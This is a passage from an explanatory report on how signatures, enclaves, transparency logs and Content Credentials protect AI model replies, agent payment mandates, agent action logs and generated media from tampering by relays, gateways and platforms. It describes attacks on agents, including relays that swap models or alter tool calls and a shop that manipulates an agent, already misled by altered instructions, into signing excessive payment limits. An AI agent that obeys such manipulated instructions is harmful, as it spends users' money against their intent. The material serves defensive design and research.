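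A relay might also be able to swap one of a provider's models for another undetected. According to Luo and colleagues, a provider needs only one key pair. If OpenAI signed with a single key, a relay that replaced GPT-6 Astra with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna would still get back a signature from the right key. The verifier would notice only if the signed part of the request included the model's name, and it is unclear from the description of sign-c whether it does.

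Signing also complicates streaming, because the signature covers the reason the reply ended, which comes last. The verifier therefore has to hold back a tool call until the whole reply has arrived. Some agents start work on an early part of a reply, and they would have to wait.

### Signing the whole reply with AEX

*AEX* takes the opposite approach to coverage. The signature covers the complete reply in canonical form, including the text and the token counts. It also covers a hash of the request, and the client chooses how strict that hash should be:

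- In full mode it covers the entire request.
- In exclude mode it covers everything except the top-level fields the client names, such as one where a company gateway adds a tracking number.
- In include mode it covers only the fields the client names, and records which of them the request didn't contain.

If the agent sends a question without offering tools but names the `tools` field in include mode, the hash records that the field was absent. A relay that adds tools then causes a mismatch. A hash over only the fields present would not detect the added tools.

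For streamed replies, AEX links the chunks in a hash chain. The chain starts from the hash of the request, and each step combines the previous value with the hash of the next chunk:

chain*ᵢ* = SHA-256(chain*ᵢ₋₁* ‖ hash of chunk *i*)

The two bars mean that one value follows the other, and each chunk is hashed together with its number. The provider signs the final value. In a toy version, each step multiplies the previous value by 31, adds the chunk's hash and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. If the chain starts at 5 and the chunks hash to 12, 7 and 20, its values are 167, 199 and 207, and the provider signs 207. A client gets 212 if it never received the second chunk, 542 if it received the first two in the wrong order, and 199 if the stream stopped after the second chunk.

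The provider can also sign intermediate values, called checkpoints, as it sends the reply. If the connection breaks after a checkpoint, the client can verify that everything before the checkpoint was genuine, and can distinguish a cut-off reply from an unsigned one.

A relay that joins two chunks into one also changes the final value, even though the text stays the same. Reordering fields doesn't break AEX, but regrouping chunks does unless the relay declares the change.

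### Receipts for agreed changes

A relay declares a change with a transform receipt. Suppose it collects a streamed reply and returns it to the agent in one piece:

1. The provider signs a statement with the final hash of its original stream.
2. The relay signs a receipt that gives this hash, the hash of the single reply, and a label for the change, such as `buffer-and-collapse/v1`.
3. The last signer in the path, which may be the relay itself, checks these statements and signs the final reply together with them.
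4. The agent's software checks every signature, confirms that the hashes join up, and confirms that the last one matches the reply it received.

Requests work the same way, so a company gateway can add its policy text and sign for it. The gateway can't loosen the client's rules, because the client's choice of fields stays fixed along the whole chain.

These receipts reveal less than DKIM2's recipes, which let a recipient undo a change. An AEX receipt contains only hashes, so the agent's software knows that the relay changed the reply but can't see how. If the relay changed one laptop to nine while collecting the stream, its receipt would look just as valid. *AEX* states that a receipt doesn't prove a change was correct or reasonable. The agent therefore has to trust the relay, as email receivers had to trust forwarders under ARC. But the agent does get a signed record that ties the relay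 to the change, and the provider could later compare the original hash with its own copy.

*VeriRouter*, published in October 2026, replaces some of that trust with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The relay commits in advance to a private set of instructions it may add, which an independent auditor approves. For each request, the relay proves that it kept the client's messages intact, added text only from that set, and chose the model by its declared method. The provider signs the reply, which takes 3.84 milliseconds on average.

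The proofs are slower, taking about 22 seconds for the choice of model and about 4 seconds for the rewrite. The user waits only about 4 seconds longer, presumably because most of the proving can happen while the model is running. If the relay keeps the same model for a whole conversation, the added delay falls to 0.11 seconds per turn.

The evidence for AEX is limited. Its designer built a prototype with a gateway, two proxies and a simulated provider on one computer. The prototype passed 60 automated tests, and in 100 timed runs the median checking time ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds across scenarios. The prototype used no real model or commercial relay, so it shows that the protocol can work as written, but not how often ordinary relays would break it.

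### Running the relay in sealed hardware

The previous designs all need providers to sign. AEGIS, by Xie and colleagues, avoids this by running the code that carries requests and replies in a hardware enclave. The rest of the relay, including customer accounts and billing, stays on the operator's ordinary server, which never receives the messages in readable form.

Before using the relay, the customer or a coding agent reads the enclave's source code and builds the program from it. The build always produces the same result, so the customer can compute and store the program's measurement, which is a hash of the program. This is pinning again, but of a program instead of a key. The operator must also record each release in a public log, which makes it hard to give one customer a special version.

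Each session then works as follows:

1. A small program on the customer's computer sends the enclave a random number.
2. The enclave returns a statement, signed by the hardware platform, that contains the random number, the measurement of the running program and a hash of the certificate for this connection.
3. The customer's program compares these with what it expects. If anything differs, it sends nothing more.
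4. If everything matches, it sends the request, and the enclave forwards it to the provider unchanged.
5. The enclave returns the reply unchanged and tells the operator's server only such things as the number of tokens used.

The operator's server chooses the account and names the provider, but it can't choose the address, because the list of permitted addresses is part of the measured program.

Xie and colleagues tried the four kinds of attack they had described for hostile relays. All four worked on an ordinary relay, and none worked on AEGIS. A small request took a median of 5.7 milliseconds longer than it would have without a relay, and 3.7 of those came from the relaying itself. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, such as one with large images. All 300 test requests to three real services succeeded.

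The part customers have to read is 851 lines long. When the researchers planted ten flaws in it, one at a time, OpenAI's Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The sample was small and each test had only one flaw, so a subtle back door by a determined operator could be harder to find.

AEGIS protects a reply's bytes by not reformatting them, so it can't convert replies from one provider's format to another's, which is one of the reasons people use relays. It depends on harmless code, an honest provider and sound hardware. It runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and researchers have broken other makers' enclaves by observing side effects of their operation. Customers also have to trust certificate authorities not to issue an attacker a certificate in the provider's name.

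The operator can also see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of a reply. Researchers have reconstructed parts of replies from such patterns, and a relay operator is well placed to do the same because it sees every connection. Padding the pieces to equal lengths would hide their sizes, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet. The operator keeps its own billing records, so AEGIS wouldn't stop it from overcharging.

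Commercial services also use enclaves. Phala runs an AI gateway in an enclave and signs a receipt containing hashes of each request and reply. It warns that a passing check shows that a reviewed version was running only if the customer compares the program with an independently obtained list of approved versions. Xie and colleagues also criticise gateways whose customers check the receipt after sending their data, because by then a dishonest gateway has already read it.

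### Cooperation, keys and refusals

| Question | sign-c | AEX | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the provider have to take part? | Yes | Yes, to vouch for the original reply | No |
| What must the customer get by another route? | The provider's key and signing policy | A list of signers to trust | The measurement of the reviewed program |
| Can the relay's operator read the messages? | Yes, unless the customer adds optional encryption | Yes | No, apart from sizes and timing |
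| Can the relay convert formats? | Untested | Yes, with a receipt | No |
| Can the relay refuse to deliver? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A provider could adopt sign-c alone, and its customers would gain protection as soon as they installed the verifier. Luo and colleagues write that a single user could also adopt it alone, but the user would have nothing to verify without a signing gateway at the provider. They tested the gateway next to the relay, where in real use it would protect nobody because the relay's operator could control it.

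Some relays would resist even if providers signed their responses. A relay that sells a cheap model under an expensive name has no reason to pass signatures on. Sign-c also requires customers to sign their requests, and if each customer used a stable key, the provider could tell apart the people behind a pooled account. Relays that exist to hide their customers would probably remove these signatures, and the provider's gateway would then reject the requests.

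An AEX client can mark the signature as required, and a service that can't supply one is supposed to return an error. This works with honest services, but a hostile relay can remove the setting from the request and the signature from the reply. The client therefore still has to refuse unsigned replies itself, which in practice means pinning.

With the open-source library *llm-sign*, the provider instead includes its TLS certificate in each reply, and the client checks it against the certificate authorities its computer already trusts. Nobody has to distribute keys in advance, and a relay can't easily get a certificate in the provider's name. The client still has to know which name to expect and that the reply should be signed. A company proxy whose root certificate is installed on the computer could also forge the provider's certificate, as it already does for websites.

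Optional encryption in sign-c hides the messages from the relay but leaves the model's name readable, so the relay can still route requests. The relay can no longer offer services that depend on reading the messages, such as choosing a model according to the difficulty of the question.

No design can force a relay to deliver a response. Users can see a refusal but may not know its cause. If their agent stops working, they may blame the verifier and turn it off, as website operators do when signature checks fail too often. A relay could encourage this by failing only on signed routes.

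### Whether providers sign their replies

As of December 2026, no major provider appears to sign its API replies. The blogger meawoppl (2026) wrote in March that every major laboratory could sign its outputs immediately and that none had. In August, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, stated that recipients still had no verifiable way to tell which model had produced a reply, and proposed a signature that would name the model and the provider. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, itself a provider, whose *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, states that users cannot check whether a reply came from the model a developer names, and gives substitution by a routing service as an example.

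OpenAI marks some of its output in other ways. Its public checker looks for Content Credentials and watermarks in images and audio files. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which OpenAI published in October, describes a watermark for text. A text watermark can suggest that a model wrote a passage, but it doesn't let an agent check that a relay didn't change any argument of a tool call.

Smaller companies do sign their responses. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* explains that every reply from its EigenAI service comes with a signature over a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined without separators. This lets one signature fit two different exchanges. The prompt "Buy 1" with the output "0 laptops" produces the same text as the prompt "Buy 10" with the output " laptops". A client that knows its own prompt can tell which exchange was signed, but an outsider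 who sees only the signed text can't. Field names and a canonical form, as in AEX, remove the ambiguity.

In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for signed replies so they could prove to other people that a text had come from OpenAI. Another participant objected that OpenAI runs thousands of servers in many data centres, some owned by other companies, and that a secret key stored so widely wouldn't stay secret. The user replied that a separate, better protected service could sign the replies afterwards. The objector also doubted that signing would earn OpenAI any money. A second thread, *Feature Request*, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to sign replies so that relays couldn't alter them, and closed automatically after 22 hours.

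Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, lets a provider commit to one model and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given reply. This is stronger than a signature, which shows only that the provider vouches for the reply. A provider could sign a cheaper model's answer, but a proof would expose the switch. The overhead is still too high for everyday use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times, compared with a few milliseconds for a signature.

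## Signed payment mandates and logs of agent actions

A signed model reply lets an agent check that nobody changed its instructions, but shops, banks and auditors need to know whether the user authorised a purchase and what the agent then did. A payment mandate, which is a signed permission to buy or pay for something, travels with the purchase, so each party can check it before going ahead. A log of the agent's actions stays behind for someone to read later, for example when the office manager disputes a charge. If an intermediary damages a mandate, the purchase usually fails and people notice, but damage to a log can go unnoticed for months.

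### Who signs what in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most detailed public design for payment mandates. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Mandate*).

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the payment method. It goes to the shop's payment processor and to the credential provider, the company that supplies the user's card details. Suppose the office manager is present and approves a laptop for $850:

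1. The shop signs the checkout, which lists the items and the total, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. The manager reads and approves them there.
3. The trusted surface signs both mandates with the manager's key, or with the key of the company that supplies the agent.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
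5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop.
6. The shop checks the mandate against its own checkout, then passes the token and a hash of the checkout to its payment processor.
7. The processor checks them, takes the payment and signs a receipt. The shop signs a receipt for the order.

Both mandates contain the same hash of the signed checkout, so a thief can't use the payment mandate for a different cart. The hash also lets the processor link the payment to the order without seeing what the manager bought. AP2 requires the shop to use a randomized signature method, because otherwise the processor could hash likely carts until one matched.

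If the manager leaves before the agent finds a laptop, the manager signs "open" mandates instead. These set limits, such as a list of allowed shops and a maximum of $900, and name the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key, and each party checks that they stay within the manager's limits.

### What the processor can check after repackaging

The processor receives everything through the shop and has no direct contact with the agent. The shop encodes the checkout as a single string and the hash covers that string, so AP2 doesn't need a canonical form for the checkout. Intermediaries can rearrange the rest of the message as long as they copy the string unchanged.

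| Change on the way | Result |
|---|---|
| The shop's software rearranges the message around the mandates | Everything verifies |
| A gateway decodes the signed checkout and writes its fields in a different order | The hash no longer matches |
| Somebody raises the amount in the payment mandate | The signature fails |
| Somebody attaches the payment mandate to a different cart | The hash doesn't match |
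| The shop misleads the agent before anybody signs | Everything verifies |

The processor can make these checks itself only if it receives the payment mandate; otherwise it relies on the credential provider's check. AP2 requires the processor to confirm that the token belongs to this checkout, and suggests putting the mandate inside the token as one way to do so. The bank that issued the card may receive even less information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer authorised. They don't routinely exchange that information now.

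A missing mandate should stop the payment, because AP2 tells the credential provider not to release a token without one. But an intermediary may be able to disable AP2 before that check. AP2 works inside other shopping protocols, including the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which uses mandates only if the shop and the agent's platform both announce support. The shop does this in a file on its website, so a CDN that served a copy from before the shop added AP2 support could switch the purchase to a checkout without mandates. Aviv and colleagues rank a similar downgrade, in the messages between agents, among their eight high-risk threats to AP2. An agent could guard against such downgrades by remembering which shops support AP2, which is another use of pinning.

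After an agent signs a purchase under an open mandate, it is not allowed to sign another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. If an intermediary loses that receipt, the agent can't try again, but the rule also prevents it from buying the same item twice by mistake.

### Identifying the agent to the shop

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, mainly helps a shop recognise an approved shopping agent. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth's signed requests.

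Visa's signature covers the website's name and the path of the page, so it fails if a CDN rewrites the path before checking the signature. An AP2 mandate doesn't cover the web address, so a rewritten path doesn't affect it. However, Visa's signature can identify an agent that is only browsing, before there is any checkout to sign. A signature on a web request is weak evidence in a later dispute, since it doesn't show that the manager agreed to pay $850. A shop could use both designs.

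### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

Aviv and colleagues show how a dishonest shop can get a user to sign excessive limits. In their example, a user wants one camera for at most $50 and won't be present for the purchase. The shop claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies the range into the mandate without restricting who gets paid. Another part of the agent should warn the user, but an earlier change to its instructions makes it accept such excuses. The user approves, the shop charges $80, and every signature verifies. Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, flag any missing payee restriction, and refuse limits the user didn't ask for.

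A marketplace can also hide the real seller. The signed mandates name only the marketplace, even when another company set the price and shipped the goods.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues looked for such gaps in AP2 and three other protocols in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026). They used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a model of a protocol. The attacker in their models can change, drop, reorder and replay messages. They examined 86 cases and found previously undocumented problems in 40. They confirmed ten representative findings with demonstrations.

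In x402, a protocol for paying for web resources, a server that takes payment on the Cardano blockchain may deliver a purchase before the transaction is confirmed. If the blockchain then drops the transaction, the seller goes unpaid even though nobody forged a message. In the model, requiring confirmation before delivery fixed this problem without blocking normal purchases.

### Little evidence from real use

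Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own testbed. x402 had more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period, but this figure doesn't measure how many payments failed because an intermediary changed them. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026 but gives no technical results. Nobody appears to have measured how often mandates survive real proxies, gateways and payment systems.

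### Eight records pass through a log aggregator

Companies often send their logs through an aggregator, a program that collects records from many machines and forwards them to storage. Aggregators commonly keep only a sample of the records to save money, remove personal data, and deliver records out of order. Suppose the manager's agent writes eight records while buying the laptop:

| Record | Action | Toy hash | What the aggregator does |
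|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for laptops | 12 | Forwards it |
| 2 | Opens a product page | 7 | Forwards it |
| 3 | Opens a page of reviews | 20 | Drops it |
| 4 | Puts a laptop in the cart | 45 | Forwards it after record 5 |
| 5 | Enters the delivery address | 3 | Removes the address |
| 6 | Adds an extended warranty | 88 | Drops it |
| 7 | Pays | 61 | Forwards it |
| 8 | Saves the receipt | 34 | Forwards it |

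An auditor later receives six records. The missing reviews don't matter, but the missing warranty would explain why the manager paid more than expected.

**Signing each record.** If the agent signs every record separately, the five unchanged records verify but record 5 fails, although the aggregator had a good reason to change it. The agent can avoid this failure by hashing the address separately with some random data and signing that hash. The aggregator can then delete the address and leave its hash in place. AP2 uses the same technique to hide parts of a mandate from parties that don't need them.

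The signatures don't show that records 3 and 6 ever existed. Signed sequence numbers would expose those two gaps, but not records missing from the end. If the aggregator had also dropped records 7 and 8, the log would appear to end at record 5.

The agent can instead link the records in a hash chain, as AEX does with the chunks of a streamed reply. With the same toy rule as before (multiply by 31, add the next hash, keep the remainder after dividing by 997) and a starting value of zero, the eight records give 12, 379, 802, 979, 442, 829, 835 and 994. The agent signs 994. The auditor's six records, put back in the right order, give 113 instead of 994.

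The mismatch shows that something is wrong, but it could result from honest sampling or a deliberate attempt to hide the warranty. The auditor also can't verify the six records that arrived unless the aggregator forwards the hashes of records 20 and 88, which it dropped. Even then, checking an early record in a long log takes a lot of data, since the auditor would need 999,999 other hashes to check the first of a million records.

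**A Merkle tree.** A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value is left. The toy rule now multiplies the left value of each pair by 31 and adds the right one:

- The four pairs of records give 379, 665, 181 and 928.
- Combining those gives 450 for records 1–4 and 557 for records 5–8.
- Combining 450 and 557 gives 549, called the root, which the agent signs.

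To check record 5, the auditor needs only three other hashes, 88, 928 and 450. Record 5's own hash, 3, combines with 88 to give 181, which combines with 928 to give 557. Combining 450 with 557 gives 549, which matches the signed root. Checking one record among a million would take only 20 other hashes. Sampling and reordering cause no failures, because each proof includes the record's position in the tree, but the aggregator must keep the hashes of the records it drops.

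Six valid proofs don't show how many records there were, so either the agent has to sign the count as well as the root, or the auditor has to get all the records and rebuild the tree.

| | Separate signatures | Hash chain | Merkle tree with signed root and count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals changed records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reveals missing records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lets an auditor check a sample | Yes | No | Yes |
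| Other hashes needed to check one of a million records | None | Up to 999,999 | 20 |

The count shows that two records are missing but not whether the aggregator was allowed to drop them. The company could set a rule that aggregators may drop page views but never purchases. The auditor could check this only if the aggregator kept each record's type and removed just the rest of a dropped record. The auditor would then see that record 6 was a change to the order.

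All of these methods also rely on the agent's software to write the records. If the software never records the warranty, the count is seven and everything still verifies. The shop's signed receipt helps here because it comes from another party.

### Putting records beyond the intermediary's reach

An operator that controls both the log and the signing key can rewrite the log after an incident and sign a new root. A transparency log, a Merkle tree that anyone with access can check and that its operator should only add to, prevents this by giving an independent party a copy of the evidence. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use for TLS. Chrome has required new public certificates to appear in such logs since 2018, which helps website owners notice certificates issued in their name without permission.

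An agent could send the root of each batch of records to a transparency log without going through the aggregator, and the log would return a signed receipt. If the aggregator or the operator later changed a record, the record would no longer match the root in the log.

The log's operator also has to prove that it hasn't altered earlier records. Suppose it published the root 450 after four records and 549 after eight. It can then supply the value 557, and anyone can check that 450 and 557 combine to give 549, so the larger tree contains the earlier one unchanged. With a real hash function, the operator couldn't find a value that made an altered history fit. It could still show different trees to different people, so outside witnesses need to compare the roots they receive.

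The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has generalised this idea to signed statements of any kind. The group began with software, where a supplier might sign a list of a program's components. The supplier sends the signed statement to a transparency service, which checks it against its rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the statement, the receipt and the service's public key can check, without contacting the service, that it logged the statement.

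An agent's action record could be such a statement. Logging it wouldn't make it true, but an intermediary could remove only the receipt, not the log entry. If the log holds only a hash, somebody also has to keep the full record, because it can't be restored from the hash.

AP2 requires no such log and leaves the storage and retrieval of dispute evidence out of scope. Aviv and colleagues warn that a mandate may become impossible to verify if its signer has since changed keys and nobody recorded which ones were trusted at the time.

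### Proposals for recording what agents do

In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), which develops standards for signing in without passwords, announced work on agent payments based on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), a July draft submitted to the IETF, relies on a companion specification to record a user's confirmation and keep an audit trail.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose tying an agent's actions to a responsible person through signed, time-limited permissions. They prove three security theorems, including one on enforcing the time limits, assuming the underlying cryptography is sound. Their proposal would help establish who was responsible for a record that reached the auditor, but it doesn't address a record that an aggregator dropped.

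## Content Credentials on images and video shared through platforms

The proof for a log can be stored apart from its records, but a picture on social media normally has its proof inside the file, and platforms rewrite most of the files they publish. The picture that the office manager's agent generated for the company's page, with its Content Credentials, is a typical case. The Content Credentials standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, started in 2021. It now has hundreds of members, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok.

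### What a manifest contains

The standard calls the signed record a manifest. The image generator builds it as follows:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as which program made it. One assertion gives the "digital source type", a code that shows whether a camera captured the picture or an AI model generated it.
2. It hashes the bytes of the file and stores the result as another assertion. This is the hard binding, which ties the manifest to that exact file. The manifest sits inside the file, so the hash has to skip the bytes that hold it.
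3. It hashes each assertion and puts the hashes in a list called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and adds a certificate that names the company.

A program called a validator verifies the signature, compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, and hashes the file again to test the hard binding. It also checks who issued the certificate, because anyone can make a key and sign a manifest with it. C2PA publishes a list of the certificate authorities it accepts.

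The signature covers the hashes of the assertions, so a later program can delete one assertion, such as a photographer's name, and the rest will still verify if the deleted assertion's hash stays in place. The agent's log could hide a delivery address in the same way. Video manifests work similarly. For streamed video, the hard binding can use a Merkle tree, so a player can check each short piece as it arrives.

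Signing a manifest doesn't make its assertions accurate. In *C2PA Investigations* (2025), a blogger examined the signed manifest on a photograph from a Leica camera. The manifest gave a focal length of zero, and its date was wrong because the photographer hadn't set the camera's clock. It also listed a lens adapter that the photographer was fairly sure he hadn't used.

### Four pixels and three hashes

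Recompressing an image changes its bytes, which breaks the hard binding. For example, a toy image of four pixels might be stored as the brightness values 200, 202, 90 and 92. The toy hash used for tool calls (multiply by 31, add the next value, keep the remainder after dividing by 997) gives 723 for these values, and the image generator signs a manifest containing that number.

| What the platform does | Pixels it publishes | Hash | Hard binding |
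|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the file unchanged | 200, 202, 90, 92 | 723 | Holds |
| Recompresses it, rounding to the nearest 10 | 200, 200, 90, 90 | 793 | Fails |
| Halves its width by averaging neighbouring pixels | 201, 91 | 340 | Fails |

Nobody would see the difference between 202 and 200, but the validator detects only that 793 doesn't match 723. Replacing the laptop in the picture with a different one would produce the same kind of mismatch.

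A canonical form can't repair this as it does for tool calls, because recompression discards information. Once values of 202 and 200 have both become 200, no rule can recover the originals.

### Signing again after an edit

The platform can keep the history intact if it signs the new version itself:

1. It checks the generator's manifest when the picture arrives and notes the result.
2. It recompresses the picture.
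3. It writes a second manifest with the new hash, 793, and an assertion that it recompressed the picture. This manifest also contains a hash of the first one.
4. It signs the second manifest with its own key and stores both in the published file.

*AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026) describes the same procedure for a phone photograph edited in Adobe Photoshop. Katz works for Encypher, which sells provenance software. The Leica photograph had been through this process too. The blogger had cropped and brightened it in Adobe's Lightroom, which added its own assertions to the camera's.

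A viewer's validator can then confirm that the platform signed the published picture and that the generator's manifest is unchanged. It can't test the generator's hard binding, because the file that hashed to 723 no longer exists. The only link between the two pictures is the platform's signed statement that one came from the other. Email's ARC headers had the same weakness. DKIM2's recipes wouldn't help, because a recipe for undoing recompression would have to contain most of the original picture.

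The second manifest is therefore a transform receipt, and its value depends on who signed it. A dishonest platform could replace the picture and sign a manifest that records only a recompression. The signed manifest would help prove the swap if somebody had kept the original.

### A file without its manifest

If the platform deletes the manifest, a normal picture remains. In a JPEG file, for example, the manifest sits in a segment that image viewers skip, so the picture opens the same way without it. C2PA says in its security guidance that the standard does not protect against the complete removal of manifests.

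Very few pictures have a manifest, so a missing one is little reason for suspicion. IPTC, the standards body for news media, runs a crawler called Metawatch that checks images from websites, many of them news sites, for manifests. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the July 2026 run found 15 manifests in 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two.

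Of the 15 manifests, 13 were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one had a good signature but a hash that no longer matched the picture. IPTC says this mismatch typically happens when a CDN re-encodes an image. The crawl can't show how often CDNs damage manifests, because a picture whose whole manifest was deleted looks the same as one that never had a manifest. To measure stripping, researchers have to upload signed files and examine what comes out.

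### Uploading a Sora video to eight platforms

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file contained a manifest with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025).

All eight platforms removed the manifest, and none gave viewers another way to read it. Only YouTube showed users a notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. It appeared in the video's description, which people see only if they open it. Google and Meta, which together own three of the platforms, and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

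One clip can't show how often a platform strips manifests or whether it treats images the same way. But eight removals out of eight suggest this was normal practice for video at the time. In response, Andrew Jenks, who chaired the coalition, said that users must have access to information on how content was made and that the industry had to keep evolving its approaches.

In a later test of nine major platforms in June 2026, only three accepted signed files automatically, according to *Digital Provenance*, a review of the field by the consultancy Rubinlake. The others were hindered by file-transfer limits, moderation procedures, or older publishing systems that strip metadata (descriptive data stored with a file).

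### Keeping, reading and showing

The Post's test combined three questions that can have different answers: whether the published file still contains the manifest, whether the platform reads the manifest before discarding it, and whether the viewer sees a label. Only the first determines whether the mark survives, since a viewer who sees a label but has no manifest must trust the platform.

The online publication Indicator has tested the labels twice. In autumn 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Some Google and Meta platforms regularly failed to label content made with their own companies' tools.

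Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes the second audit, from March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved, partly because Google had begun to attach manifests more consistently.

Much of the remaining variation comes from where companies put IPTC's digital source type. OpenAI and Google put it inside a signed C2PA manifest. Meta AI writes the same code into an unsigned metadata field that IPTC designed for photographs. A platform that checks only one of these places misses content marked in the other.

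| Platform | Kept the manifest, October 2025 | What it recognised, March 2026 | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | No | Manifests from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's field | 67% |
| Pinterest | No | OpenAI's manifests and Meta's field, but not Google's manifests | 67% |
| YouTube | No | OpenAI's manifests, but not Meta's field | About 50% |
| TikTok | No | Not Meta's field | About a third |
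| Instagram | No | Meta's field, but not manifests | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score but recognised different content. Pinterest missed Google's manifests because its software couldn't interpret the form of assertion Google used, which was more complex than OpenAI's. Google and OpenAI also followed different versions of the standard. Thomson and Pauly found the same problem in network protocols, where software handles the variants it has already processed but fails on others that the standard allows.

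The unsigned field helped label Meta's content, but it can't prove anything because anybody can add, change or delete it. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both the field and the manifest, which gives a label the best chance of appearing, though viewers can verify only the manifest.

A platform can also read the manifest without showing users anything. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people leading C2PA's work, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes used it only for internal purposes. The improvement between the two audits isn't evidence that platforms had stopped stripping manifests, because a platform could label every AI picture correctly and still strip the manifest that others need to check the file.

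### Why platforms and CDNs remove manifests

Ordinary image software is probably the most common cause of lost Content Credentials. To make a picture smaller, a server decodes the file into pixels and writes a new file from them. Many image libraries copy no metadata to the new file unless a developer asks for it, and software written before C2PA wouldn't recognise the manifest. The proxies that Honda and colleagues studied dropped TCP options as a similar side effect.

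Images can lose their attribution on websites as well as on social platforms. *Drupal Image Attribution and Content Credentials* (van Loon and Jason, 2026) reports that photographs on Dutch heritage websites can show the creator's name on the page but lose it when somebody downloads the file. Maurice van Loon wrote two add-ons for Drupal, a program for running websites, to address the problem.

File size is another reason. A manifest contains certificates and often a small preview of the picture, and can take up tens of kilobytes. That adds little to a large photograph, but it can be larger than a small thumbnail, and a busy site may send millions of thumbnails.

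Protecting the people who upload files is also a good reason for platforms to delete some metadata. Phone photos often include the location where they were taken, and manifests can add an identity. Masnick (2026) relays a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to investigative reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country during installation. The footage involves no AI, but its metadata might still reveal who she is.

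Katz replies to this kind of worry that most C2PA assertions are optional, that programs can redact sensitive ones, and that a certificate can use a pseudonym. These measures help only if the filmmaker knows what her software is adding. Removing everything is safer for her, but World Privacy Forum points out that the absence of C2PA metadata can lower trust in a file, so wider use of manifests would make her anonymous footage look less reliable.

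### Ways to preserve them

One option for a platform or website that compresses media is to display a small version and offer the original file, with its manifest, for download. The hard binding then holds for the downloaded file, but the platform has to store the original and passes on any private information in it.

A CDN can sign a second manifest. Cloudflare added a setting for this to its image service in February 2025. By default, the service discards most metadata when it resizes a picture. With the setting on, it keeps the existing manifest, adds a record of the resizing and signs the result with Cloudflare's certificate. The website's owner has to turn it on, so sites whose owners don't know about Content Credentials continue to strip them. The setting also can't restore credentials that a publishing system removed before the picture reached the CDN.

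A platform that re-signs content could protect a filmmaker's identity by redacting her name instead of deleting her whole manifest. The rest of the manifest would still be verifiable because the claim holds only a hash of the assertion that contains her name.

The image generator can also keep a copy of the manifest on a server and link the image to it with a watermark or a fingerprint of the image's appearance (a soft binding). Software can then find the manifest after a platform has removed it from the file. Writing the source type in two places, as IPTC advises, is the simplest measure, but a platform that deletes all metadata will delete both.

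### Attacks on the manifests that survive

Even if every platform preserved manifests, it isn't clear how much people should rely on them. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the first comprehensive independent analysis of C2PA's security, concludes that the standard fails to meet its own security goals. The paper covers the specification, several validators and C2PA's product certification programme, and includes a mathematical analysis of the core protocols.

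The specification is meant to ensure that a validator detects any tampering with the manifest and any change to the protected parts of the file. The analysts consider three further goals essential: the signer and validator should agree on when the signing took place, different validators should reach the same verdict, and a validator should detect a change to any part of the file.

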